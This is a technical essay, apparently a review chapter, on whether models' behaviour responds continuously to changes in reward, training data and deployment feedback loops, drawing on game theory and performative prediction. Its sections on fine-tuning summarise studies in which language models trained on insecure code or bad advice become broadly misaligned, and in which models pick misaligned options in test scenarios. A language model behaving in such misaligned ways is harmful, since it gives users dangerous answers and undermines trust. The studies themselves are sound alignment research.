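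When a language model writes, its state is the text so far and its action is the next token. Let Q(s, a) be the largest total reward the model can expect after taking action a in state s, where each further step multiplies later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1. Then

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (the average, over next states s′, of the largest Q(s′, a′)).

If two reward functions differ by at most r everywhere, and D is the largest difference between their optimal values, then the Bellman optimality equation gives D ≤ r + γD, so D ≤ r/(1 − γ). Optimal values are therefore continuous in the reward, although at γ = 0.99 they can change by up to 100 times as much as the reward.

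The best action can jump even when the highest available reward changes continuously. Suppose an agent makes one decision, where action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives a reward of 1 + δ. The highest available reward is 1 if δ is negative and 1 + δ otherwise, which is continuous in δ. But the only best action is A when δ is negative and B when δ is positive, however small δ is. At δ = 0 both are best. The set of best actions is upper hemicontinuous, because a limit of best actions is still a best action, but it can shrink suddenly. Here, A drops out of the set as soon as δ rises above 0. Any rule that selects one best action must therefore jump at δ = 0. A rule that mixes tied actions evenly also jumps, from choosing B half the time at δ = 0 to always choosing it when δ is positive.

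Xu proves that this happens wherever finitely many actions tie. The proof raises the optimal value of one tied action by ε and solves the equation above for the reward function that produces the new values. This reward function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, but it makes the chosen action the only best one. If the policy had mixed m tied actions evenly, switching to the chosen action moves (m − 1)/m of the probability, no matter how small ε is.

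The policy is stable away from ties. Xu shows that it varies continuously if each state has a single best action for all nearby rewards. With a finite vocabulary, this means the best token stays the same. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that small changes in the values can alter the best action only where the second-best action has nearly the same value. If rewards change by at most r, one action's value may fall by r/(1 − γ) while another's rises by as much, so the best action can change only where the gap between them is at most 2r/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a reward change of 0.001 can alter the best action only where that gap is 0.2 or less.

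A fixed point can still exist when actions tie if a policy can mix the tied actions freely, as the even mix in Death in Damascus showed. But if a developer retrained the agent in that problem and always deployed a single action, the agent would alternate between the two cities forever. A developer who allowed mixtures might also miss the stable policy, because every mixture earns the same reward at that policy, so the reward does not favour the even one.

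A similar jump can occur inside a learning algorithm, even if the environment never reacts. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) describes an agent that starts in state A and goes either left, through B and then D, or right, through C and then E. Going right earns 2 and going left earns 0. The agent's value estimates cannot distinguish B from E, or C from D. If it goes left, it learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth 1, so C also appears to be worth 1 and going right looks better. If it goes right, it learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth 3, so B appears to be worth 3 and going left looks better. If the agent goes right with probability ρ, its estimate is 3ρ for B and 1 + ρ for C. It therefore switches to the left when ρ is above ½ and to the right when ρ is below ½, just as the city in the hospital example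 does the opposite of what the forecast assumed.

This algorithm has no fixed point because it always selects one action. *Truncated Emphatic Temporal Difference Methods for Prediction and Control* (2021) credits Daniela De Farias and Benjamin Van Roy with showing in 2000 that, more generally, value iteration with approximate values and top-scoring actions may have no fixed point. It contrasts this with policies that vary continuously with the values, such as softmax policies. In Young and Sutton's example, a softmax policy has a fixed point at ρ = ½, where it earns only half as much as the agent would by always going right.

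### Testing the policy cliff

Xu argues that ties are common in language models, because a reward that checks only the final answer gives the same score to every chain of reasoning that reaches it. A small extra reward can then decide between them. In an example Xu takes from Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, a model receives 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.0003 for each token its response is over or under the requested length. The model learned to control the length of its responses without becoming less accurate. The penalty per token is small, but missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, so this is not evidence that an arbitrarily small reward can shift a policy.

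Xu also perturbed the training of a 72-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5-VL. The model learned from prompts about safety, human values and general topics, with a separate reward model for each. In one comparison, Xu trained two versions on the same data with slightly different safety reward models. In the other, Xu removed about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu reports that both changes caused large shifts in scores on safety and human-value benchmarks that differed from the training data.

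These results are consistent with the theorem but hardly test it. Xu calls the change to the reward model slight without giving its size, and a test of continuity would need a series of smaller and smaller changes. Xu also acknowledges that noise in training makes repeated runs differ, so a second run with the original reward model might have produced a similar shift. Comparing several runs with each reward model would separate the effect of the change from the noise.

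The training objective also differed from the theorem's because it included a KL penalty, with weight 0.001, for moving away from a reference model. As in the preference games discussed earlier, the exact optimum for such an objective is unique and varies continuously with the reward, though very steeply at this weight. If we ignore how the algorithm rescales rewards, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds of a response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Xu lists the lack of systematic empirical validation among the paper's limitations.

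### Abrupt changes during fine-tuning

Researchers can test for jumps more gradually with emergent misalignment, by inspecting a model many times during a single training run. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then produced the same effect with a very small set of added weights. They reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, and a sudden change in the direction of those weights.

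In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this transition by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and saving its weights every five steps. The direction of the weights turned suddenly around step 200 of the first training phase, but misalignment did not rise at the same point, and later phases showed no such turn. The model also seemed to recover almost instantly when they retrained it on as few as 40 examples of good advice, after which further bad advice no longer misaligned it. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, further bad advice could misalign the model again.

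The way researchers score behaviour can also make a gradual change look sudden. Rao and colleagues followed earlier work in counting a coherent answer as misaligned if another model rated its alignment below 30 out of 100. If every answer's rating slipped from 31 to 29, the reported misalignment rate would go from 0% to 100%. Averaging over many prompts can instead make sudden changes look more gradual. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) found that responses to different prompts changed abruptly at different times during training.

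In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They used two random seeds per model and saved about eight checkpoints in each run of roughly 40 steps. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed about as aligned as its control until step 8, by which time it had learned 93% of the coding task. Its alignment then deteriorated sharply. It ended 3.1 points below its control on a ten-point scale, and 4.4 points below with the other seed. The model saw several hundred new examples between checkpoints, so the deterioration was sharp only on that scale of training. The paper also cites Arnold and Lörch (2025), who divided the behavioural change in such training into phases and found that alignment made up only about 3% of the total change and deteriorated last, after the model's style and persona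 had shifted.

The same training data led to different outcomes with different seeds. Qwen3-235B remained free of significant misalignment up to step 24 with one seed but only up to step 12 with the other. Three other models became significantly misaligned with only one seed. Classifying misalignment as significant or not exaggerates some of the differences, since Llama-3.1-70B ended 2.06 points below its control with the seed classed as significant and 0.99 points below with the other. Even so, training data alone do not determine the trained model. An argument that treats retraining as a map from data to a model has to hold the seed fixed or use a probability distribution over the models training might produce.

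In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. But an internal feature that the team associates with toxic characters was already more active at 5% bad data, when measured misalignment was still zero. A gradual change inside the model can therefore look sudden if the misalignment score stays at zero during its early stages.

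In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o on mixtures with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% correct data. Performance in finance, health and law rose steeply between 10% and 25% correct and then levelled off. The mixtures are too widely spaced to show whether there is a threshold between them, and the paper is inconsistent about how harmful small amounts of incorrect data are.

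None of these experiments shows a strict discontinuity. If a model samples its responses, the probability of each response varies continuously with the weights, so a sudden transition during training means either that the probability changes steeply with the weights in that region or that the weights changed a lot in one step. The trained model, however, need not vary continuously with the training data.

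### Asking a model to randomise

Models respond much more abruptly when a prompt asks them to randomise. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate requests for each value of p. All eight models behaved almost like a step function, answering "0" nearly always when p was below one half and "1" nearly always when it was above. With p = 0.45, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" only 2% of the time. Raising the sampling temperature to its maximum made almost no difference.

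The models had no trouble working out the right probabilities. In one of Yang and Zhang's tasks, a fragment of genetic sequence matched two genes equally well, and the models had to assign it to one of them so that the totals would reflect how active each gene was. Of the previous fragments, 1,000 had gone to gene A and 1,500 to gene B. The five models tested on this task concluded that they should choose A with probability 40%, but they almost always chose B.

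*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) found the same problem in six newer models. Foster asked each model to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, using nine values from 1% to 99%, with and without access to a random number generator. The table gives the average gap between the stated and observed frequencies when the models could reason before answering.

| Model | Without the generator | With the generator |
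|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 points | 2.1 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 points | 1.0 points |

Someone who always picked the more likely letter would have an average gap of 15.4 points if they split their choices evenly at 50%, and 21 points if they always picked the same letter at 50%. Without the generator, all six models have gaps in this range. With it, they do about as well as possible, since chance alone would produce a gap of about 2.5 points for the first three models and 1.3 points for the other three, which gave more answers.

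Showing the models their previous choices did not make their later choices random. When Foster asked for ten choices between two letters, each with a 50% chance, all 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. Five of the six models switched letters from one choice to the next at least 80% of the time, so an opponent who saw the last choice could usually guess the next. Yang and Zhang likewise found that frequencies came closer to the target when a model gave several answers in one reply, but the totals varied too little from one reply to the next to be random.

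Mixing actions also requires choosing their probabilities. Foster tested this with a version of matching pennies in which the first player, Row, wants to match the other player's choice, and varied Row's prize for matching on one action, "Top". In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever the prize, because this leaves the other player indifferent. At the largest prize, however, the models that reasoned without a generator chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of cases. In an earlier experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, people chose Top 96% of the time.

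Access to a generator helped models only if they used it. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna used it in most games, and an opponent who knew their habits would have had no statistically detectable advantage. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of its decisions when the game was symmetric but in only 7% when Row's prize was larger. Against Gemma 4 and the other three models, such an opponent could earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. An earlier study, *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), found that weaker models played predictably whatever the prompt said, while stronger ones randomised more when told that random play was the equilibrium.

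These results matter for existence proofs that rely on mixed strategies. A model that plays almost deterministically and has no random number generator is in effect limited to pure strategies, which do not form a convex set. With a generator, current models can play a mixture that someone specifies, but they may not choose the equilibrium mixture themselves.

### Small changes in wording

An overall frequency of one half can also come from predictable choices. In the symmetric version of the game, Gemma 4 played Row and reasoned about its choice 1,440 times, and it always picked the action the prompt listed first. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so Gemma 4 picked each one exactly 50% of the time.

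Even the letters used to label the actions affected which ones models chose when they had to answer immediately. Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 percentage points less often when its label was J than when it was F, and Nemotron chose an action 48 points more often when its label was Z than when it was W. Changing the labels does not change the game. An estimate of a model's policy from one version of a prompt may therefore be badly wrong for another, and an equilibrium calculated for the game may not describe how the model plays it under a particular wording.

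Numbers in a prompt can also cause abrupt changes, because a model reads them as tokens. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* found that output could change sharply at points where the model began splitting a number into tokens differently. A smoothly rising forecast may therefore reach a language model as a series of quite different inputs.

### A jump or a steep slope

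No finite experiment can show that a response jumps. If a model's answer seems to switch from 0 to 1 as the stated probability passes 50%, a continuous response that stays at 0 up to 49.99%, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 50.01%, would produce the same results at every whole percentage except possibly 50%. Testing more values only narrows the interval in which the rise must occur.

Collecting more data at random points does not help either, as economists know from studies of cutoffs. A school district might send pupils who score below a certain mark to summer school, and a researcher might test whether later results jump at that mark. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (Bertanha and Moreira, 2016) discusses why such a test cannot work without further assumptions. For any real jump, there is a continuous curve so steep that the data would almost certainly look the same. A test that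 wrongly reports a jump for continuous curves at most 5% of the time therefore also detects real jumps at most 5% of the time.

The researcher can avoid this problem by assuming a limit on the slope. If a continuous response is never steeper than K, it can change by at most K·h over a step of size h, so any larger change must include a jump. A particular K seems hard to justify for a trained model.

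An experiment can only measure how much a response changes over the smallest step tested. Yang and Zhang asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose between two words, using 11 pairs. On average, the model chose the first-listed word 75.5% of the time when its stated probability was 50%, but never when it was 49%. The response changed by 75.5 percentage points over a step of one point, so it either jumps or has a slope of at least 75.5 somewhere between the two values.

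Gentle slopes take far more replies to measure than steep ones. If a frequency near one half changes by 0.01, an experimenter would need about 19,000 replies at each of the two values to estimate that change to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

Some arguments do not depend on whether such a response jumps. Banach's theorem requires a map that brings every pair of inputs closer together, so it does not apply if even one pair of outputs is clearly further apart than its inputs. A steep response is also a problem for an oracle that reports whole percentages. If people responded to its forecasts as steeply as Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to stated probabilities, a continuous response would still guarantee an exact fixed point, but the error bound given earlier for the nearest whole percentage would be at least 38 percentage points.

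## What has been measured when people and institutions respond to models

The outcome of a retraining loop or a published forecast also depends on how people respond, and the existence theorems usually need that response to be continuous. Most of the relevant measurements come from cutoffs, where a small difference in a score changes a decision. One person's treatment may jump when their score crosses the cutoff, often without a jump in the response map. The response map jumps only if an arbitrarily small change to the model changes the data from the whole population by at least a fixed amount.

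### People who know the cutoff

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, study people who can change their features to get a better decision. Being accepted is worth γ to each person, and changing features from x to x′ costs c(x, x′). A person with features x therefore chooses the x′ that maximises

γ · f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f(x′) is 1 if the classifier accepts x′ and 0 if it doesn't.

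If the classifier accepts every score of at least θ, a rejected person who knows θ does best to stay put or move exactly to θ, like the loan applicants described earlier. Scores therefore pile up at the cutoff and leave an empty range just below it. Differences in how hard it is to raise a score affect who moves, but everyone who moves goes to θ. If people optimise only approximately, some overshoot, but the range below the cutoff stays empty.

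For example, suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and someone with a true score of x repays with probability x, whatever score they later present. If nobody changed their score, a bank that wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible would set the cutoff at 0.5. Now suppose everyone is willing to raise their score by up to 0.2 to get a loan. With a cutoff of 0.6, all applicants with true scores between 0.4 and 0.6 move to 0.6. On average they repay half the time, so the bank has no reason to exclude them, and it has no reason to accept anyone who remains below the cutoff. The cutoff of 0.6 is therefore stable, as is every higher cutoff up to and including 0.7.

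This stability disappears if 10% of applicants, chosen at random, never change their scores. At a cutoff of 0.6, some of them still score between 0.5 and 0.6, where they are more likely than not to repay, so the bank lowers the cutoff to 0.5. Applicants with true scores between 0.3 and 0.5 then move to 0.5. They repay only 40% of the time, so the bank raises the cutoff just enough to exclude them, and a slightly better group moves to the new cutoff. If the bank sets cutoffs in steps of 0.01, the cutoff climbs from 0.50 to 0.60 over ten rounds of retraining, then drops back to 0.50 and the cycle repeats.

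Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no stable cutoff exists in such settings whenever some but not all people fail to respond. In their simulation of 100,000 people, retraining oscillated substantially even when nearly everyone responded.

The response map in the bank example is continuous. Raising the cutoff by a small δ shifts the data by an earth mover's distance of about 0.36δ, because most of those who respond move by δ and few change whether they respond. The discontinuity is in the bank's number of errors, which jumps when a proposed cutoff passes the applicants bunched at θ. The existence theorem for stable models assumes a loss that is continuous and convex in the model's parameters, and the number of errors is neither.

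### Noisy responses

Jagadeesan and colleagues instead propose a noisy-response model, in which each person responds to a cutoff of θ + η, where η is that person's own error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Some people aim too high and change more than they need to, while others aim too low and are still rejected. The pile at the cutoff spreads into a smooth hump, and the empty range fills in. If two cutoffs differ by δ, the probability of any event in the resulting data differs by at most δ/(2σ).

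The slope of the bank's error rate then varies continuously with both the cutoff it has deployed and the one it is considering. This guarantees a locally stable cutoff, even if some people do not respond. Such a cutoff is a local minimum or a stationary point of the error rate on the data that results from deploying it, so the guarantee is about as weak as first-order stability was for neural networks. In the simulation, noise with a variance of 0.1 greatly reduced the oscillations. With very little noise, the guarantee barely limits how steep the response can be. At σ = 0.01, the bound allows the data to change completely when the cutoff moves by 0.02.

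Each person's response still jumps in this model, because someone who believes the cutoff is 0.63 either moves to 0.63 or stays put. The population's response is smooth because different people make different mistakes. An error that everyone shares, such as a misprinted cutoff, would not smooth it.

Noise also affects which cutoff is optimal. If every applicant in the bank example responds perfectly, the best cutoff is 0.7, because everyone with a true score of at least 0.5 is willing to reach it and no one else is. But applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 then have to raise their scores to get a loan that the bank wanted to give them anyway. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that, within a broad class of models, assuming perfect responses leads to the highest optimal cutoff and the greatest burden on good applicants.

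### Do scores pile up at cutoffs?

The case for noisy responses rests partly on three sets of scores that other researchers had examined.

| Scores | Cutoff | Jump in the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| US credit scores, 2003 | 620, common for prime-rate loans | None visible |
| Restaurant ratings on Yelp | Points where a rating rounds up to the next half star | None significant |
| New York high-school exit exams, before the 2012 grading reform | Designated pass marks | Yes |
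| The same exams, after the reform | Designated pass marks | None visible |

Teachers caused the jump in the exam scores by deliberately moving some scores just above the cutoffs, which they knew while grading. When the reform largely removed this opportunity, the jump disappeared, although students still had strong reasons to pass. People who know a rule exactly and can control a score exactly can therefore produce the cluster of scores just above a cutoff that the theory predicts.

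The smooth distributions are weaker evidence. Scores would also be smooth if nobody responded to the cutoff, or if different people faced different cutoffs. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders may use different cutoffs and consider more than the credit score. These comparisons show how scores were distributed under one fixed rule, so they do not measure how the distribution changes when the rule changes.

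A field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight gives more direct evidence of noise. Participants used an app that imitated a digital lender, and they earned a reward if the app predicted that they had a high income. When the researchers revealed the app's formula, participants tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Without the formula, they often failed to change it in the right direction.

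### Institutions that act on a threshold

A hospital or a school can follow a cutoff more exactly than an individual can. Many hospitals give special care to newborns who weigh less than 1,500 grams. *Early Life Health Interventions and Academic Achievement* (Bharadwaj, Løken and Neilson, 2013) compared babies on either side of such a cutoff in Chile and Norway, and found that those who received the extra care were less likely to die and later had higher test scores. *Spillover Effects of Early-Life Medical Interventions* (Daysal, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) found better health and higher test scores among babies below the cutoff in Denmark. In both studies, outcomes jump as a baby's weight crosses the cutoff. Because the cutoff is a medical convention, the studies do not show what happens when someone retrains a model.

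Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts uses a model to estimate each pupil's chance of graduating on time, then labels the pupil as low, moderate or high risk. For most pupils, the high-risk label applies when the estimate is below about 0.755. The state recommends that schools help high-risk pupils first, so the label is supposed to be self-defeating.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared pupils just above and just below each line.

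| Change of label | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% interval | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both intervals include zero, and Perdomo and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the labels had no effect. Even if the true effect of the high-risk label were 4.8 points, a study with this margin of error would find a statistically significant effect only about 28% of the time. The method also assumes, as any test for a jump must, that graduation rates would have varied smoothly across the line without the labels.

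The labels may have changed little about how schools treated pupils. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools received no set instructions on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded how the schools responded.

Two later papers describe the result with more confidence. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) write that the Wisconsin study showed empirically that the likelihood of graduation "has a discontinuous jump" at the cutoff. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), they cite the study as one reason to call the assumption of a weak and smooth response "patently false in practice". Perdomo also co-wrote the Wisconsin study, but its estimate supports neither statement.

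The evidence from online search is much stronger. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results. More than 80 people used it for five months and made about 57,000 searches. On Google, moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. Combining a lower position with advertisements or shopping boxes brought the reduction to 66%.

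A search engine ranks results by score, so a small change to the algorithm can swap two results with almost equal scores and move many clicks from one to the other. The experiment measured the effect of such swaps, but not how many a small change would cause.

### When averaging removes a jump

Suppose a small change to the search algorithm swaps the top two results in 1% of searches, and these searches are typical. Clicks on the results that used to be first then fall by about 0.4% overall. If smaller changes cause proportionally fewer swaps, the total number of clicks varies continuously with the algorithm, even though clicks jump in each affected search.

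The same can happen with the dropout labels. Suppose that pupils' chances of graduating without a high-risk label are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and that the label really does add 0.048. A pupil gets the label if the forecast is below 0.755. The model knows each pupil's unlabelled chance x, but retraining can adjust only one number θ, so that every forecast is x + θ. The share of pupils who get the label is 2(0.255 − θ), and under squared error the best-fitting value of θ on the resulting data is

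G(θ) = 0.048 × 2(0.255 − θ) ≈ 0.0245 − 0.096θ.

This map is a contraction, and retraining converges to θ ≈ 0.022. Every pupil's chance of graduating jumps when their forecast crosses the threshold, but a small change in θ moves only a few pupils across it.

If every pupil instead has the same 0.74 chance of graduating without the label, averaging does not help. With θ = 0, everyone gets the label and 78.8% graduate, so retraining sets θ to 0.048. The forecasts then rise to 0.788, nobody gets the label, and 74% graduate, so retraining sets θ back to 0. Averaging fails in the same way when one authority makes a single decision for everybody, as the city did in the hospital example.

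A stable model may be right only on average. In the first case, the model's forecasts are 2.2 points too high for unlabelled pupils and 2.6 points too low for labelled ones. For a pupil whose chance without the label is between 0.707 and 0.755, no forecast would come true, for the same reason as in the hospital example. If a model set each pupil's forecast separately, its forecasts for these pupils would keep alternating. So whether averaging helps depends on the model as well as the population.

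When people act on a threshold, the data respond discontinuously to the model if the model can put a substantial share of the population exactly at the cutoff, as when all the pupils have the same forecast. Farina and Perdomo write that the response is discontinuous whenever people act on a threshold, but the model with a single adjustable number is a counterexample.

### Loops over several rounds

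Observing a whole loop requires data from several rounds of deployment and retraining, and few studies have such data.

| Loop | What happened | Was the response map measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated bank with applicants who adjust their features | Settled when feedback was weak, but not when it was strong | No; the researchers chose it |
| Simulated cutoff with some people who never respond | Cycled; noisy responses reduced the swings | No; the researchers chose it |
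| Wisconsin dropout warnings | Not established | Only the effect of crossing each line, imprecisely |
| Generative models trained on their own output | In theory, settles if enough of the data is real | No |
| Language models pretrained on text about AI | One round only | At a few points |

Wisconsin's education department trained new models every year, using the five most recent groups of pupils whose graduation results it knew. The model that scored eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. If the department followed the same schedule in earlier years, every pupil in the study's evaluation was scored by a model trained on pupils who had never been scored, so the evaluation covers only the first round of the feedback loop. The system ran until 2023, so the department may hold data from a few later rounds.

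Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that an institution could use such data to check whether its current model is stable, by seeing whether a newly fitted model does better on them. In Wisconsin, a response of a few points might be hard to detect among much larger errors. Among White pupils with an 80% graduation rate, the average score was around 0.35, and among comparable non-White pupils it was nearer 0.6.

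When a generative model's output enters the training data of its successors, that output becomes part of the response to the model. The simplest case is a normal distribution repeatedly fitted to samples from the previous fit. With unlimited samples, each fit would reproduce the one before, so every distribution is a fixed point and nothing pulls the process back towards the original data. Finite samples make the process drift despite these fixed points. With 100 samples per round and the usual maximum-likelihood fit, the variance shrinks by an average of 1% per round, so its expected value after 100 rounds is 37% of the original.

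Adding real data in every round can stop the drift. If a share λ of the data is real, the samples are unlimited, and the mean is correct, each round multiplies the error in the variance by 1 − λ, so the process settles at the true variance. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2023 proof by Bertrand and colleagues that retraining converges for a more general class of generative models if the share of generated data is small enough.

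The effect of training on model outputs also depends on how the model produces them. Suppose that 60% of real examples have label A and that a model labels half of the next training set. If the model samples labels at the rates it has learned, the share of A stays at 60%. If it always gives the most likely label, the share rises to 80% and stays there. Taori and Hashimoto showed in 2023 that a form of calibration is enough to keep such loops stable in a simple model of bias amplification. Researchers worry that large language models could undergo "model collapse", losing important parts of the original distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this scenario hypothetical.

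Text about AI could create a slower loop, in which people write about how AI systems behave, developers train new systems on that text, and people then write about the new systems. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested how training on such text affects a model's behaviour. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. In two versions, synthetic documents about AI systems made up about 1% of the training text. The systems behaved well in one version's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then gave the models scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option.

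| Training text | Misaligned choices, in scenarios like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Before further training, the response was self-fulfilling, but good examples had a large effect that carried over to other scenarios, while bad examples had a small effect that did not. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

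Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good examples. But the model that had seen extra bad examples was now less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. If that result holds up, the full training process does not preserve order, so Tarski's theorem cannot guarantee a fixed point for this loop, even though its first stage looks self-fulfilling.

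Adding documents only near the end of the initial training had a larger effect, before the further training, than spreading far more of them throughout. A response map for this loop would therefore have to account for the order of the training text as well as its content. The experiment also did not measure the other half of the loop, which is how AI systems' behavior affects what people write about them.

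## Randomising over models or forecasts

Because the continuity of a response is so hard to establish, Farina and Perdomo do without it by letting a company randomise over models. The company draws a model θ from a mixture μ, deploys it and collects data from D(θ), so the data depend on which model it drew. A mixture is stable to within α if, for every single model φ,

average of DPR(θ, θ) ≤ average of DPR(θ, φ) + α,

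where both averages are over models θ drawn from μ. The left side is the loss that the company incurs, and the first term on the right is the loss that φ would have had on the same data. The smallest α that satisfies the condition is the mixture's gap. If the company always draws the same model, the gap is zero exactly when that model is performatively stable.

Both averages weight each model's losses by its probability, so they are linear in the probabilities even if D jumps from one model to the next.

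### Low regret produces a stable mixture

Suppose a learner deploys models θ₁, …, θ_T in turn and observes one data point z_t from D(θ_t) each time. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same points. Farina and Perdomo prove that drawing one of these T models with equal probability gives a mixture that is stable to within the regret divided by T, on average over the random data.

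1. Fix a rival φ, and let a_t = ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − ℓ(z_t; φ). These differences add up to at most the regret, because φ does no better than the best model in hindsight.
2. The learner picks θ_t before z_t appears. Given everything up to that moment, the expected value of a_t is DPR(θ_t, θ_t) − DPR(θ_t, φ).
3. The expected sum of these DPR differences is therefore also at most the regret. Dividing by T gives the average amount by which φ beats the mixture, and φ could be any model.

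The distribution map is used only in step 2, to generate z_t, so two almost identical models may produce completely different data. The learner must have low regret even when the data depend on the model it has just deployed, but simple methods achieve this for convex losses. Online gradient descent takes a small step after every data point, and its regret is at most 1.5·G·W·√T, where G bounds the size of the gradients and W is the greatest distance between two models. The gap then shrinks like 1/√T. If the loss is strongly convex, refitting to all past data gives regret that grows only like log T. Mixtures are therefore easy to find even where finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete.

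The same proof covers several companies whose models jointly affect the data, although their random draws may then have to be correlated. It also covers people who respond to the whole history of models. The result is then weaker, because it only compares the sequence of models with fixed models on the data that the sequence produced. It does not show what would happen if the company deployed the same models again in a different order.

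### The threshold example again

In the simplest example without a stable model, the outcome is 1 if θ is at most ½ and 0 otherwise. Refitting to the latest data makes the model alternate between 0 and 1. Both models are always wrong, so an even mixture of them has a squared-error loss of 1. Half the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, so always predicting ½ would have had a loss of ¼ on the same data. The mixture's gap is therefore ¾.

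If the company refits to all past data, each new model is the average of the outcomes so far.

| Round | Model | Outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 3/5 | 0 | 9/25 |

From then on the model is ½ in every odd round and ½ + 1/(2(t − 1)) in every even round t. The even mixture of the first 100 models has a gap of about 0.025, and with 1,000 models the gap is about 0.003. The average loss approaches ¼, the lowest loss any single model can have on its own data, so here the mixture is nearly optimal as well as nearly stable, though stable mixtures are not nearly optimal in general.

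The guarantee for refitting depends on keeping all the data, so it does not apply to Wisconsin's education department, which used only the five most recent groups of pupils.

### A proof from the minimax theorem

In a follow-up paper of September 2026, Farina and Perdomo prove the existence of nearly stable mixtures without any learning. Imagine a developer who picks a mixture μ and a critic who picks a rival φ. The developer pays the critic the amount by which φ beats μ on the data that μ produces. If the critic had to name φ first, the developer could deploy φ itself and pay nothing. Maurice Sion's minimax theorem of 1958 gives conditions under which the developer can do equally well, to within any margin, when moving first:

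- the models form a compact convex set;
- the payment is linear in μ, which holds for any distribution map;
- the payment is continuous and concave in φ, which holds if the loss is continuous and convex in the model, because the loss of φ enters with a minus sign.

So for every α above zero, some mixture of finitely many models has a gap below α, but the gap may never reach zero. In the threshold example, a mixture with zero gap would have to draw models above ½ half the time, but each of those models has a loss above ¼, and always predicting ½ would do better.

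Without convexity, even an approximate version can fail. Suppose that deploying θ, a number from 0 to 1, produces the data point θ, and the loss of φ on a data point z is 1 − (φ − z)². The data then respond continuously to the deployed model, but every model is the worst possible one for its own data. Farina and Perdomo show that every mixture has a gap of at least ¼.

Neither proof applies to neural networks, because their losses are not convex in their weights. In the earlier example of a loss with a hill in the middle, yθ − θ² with y = εθ, the even mixture of −1 and 1 is exactly stable only if people respond to the mixture as a whole, which makes y zero. If the data depend on the model drawn, the mixture has a loss of −1 + ε, while always using the model 1 on the same data would give a loss of −1. The gap is therefore ε, and no other mixture has a smaller one.

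### How many models to deploy

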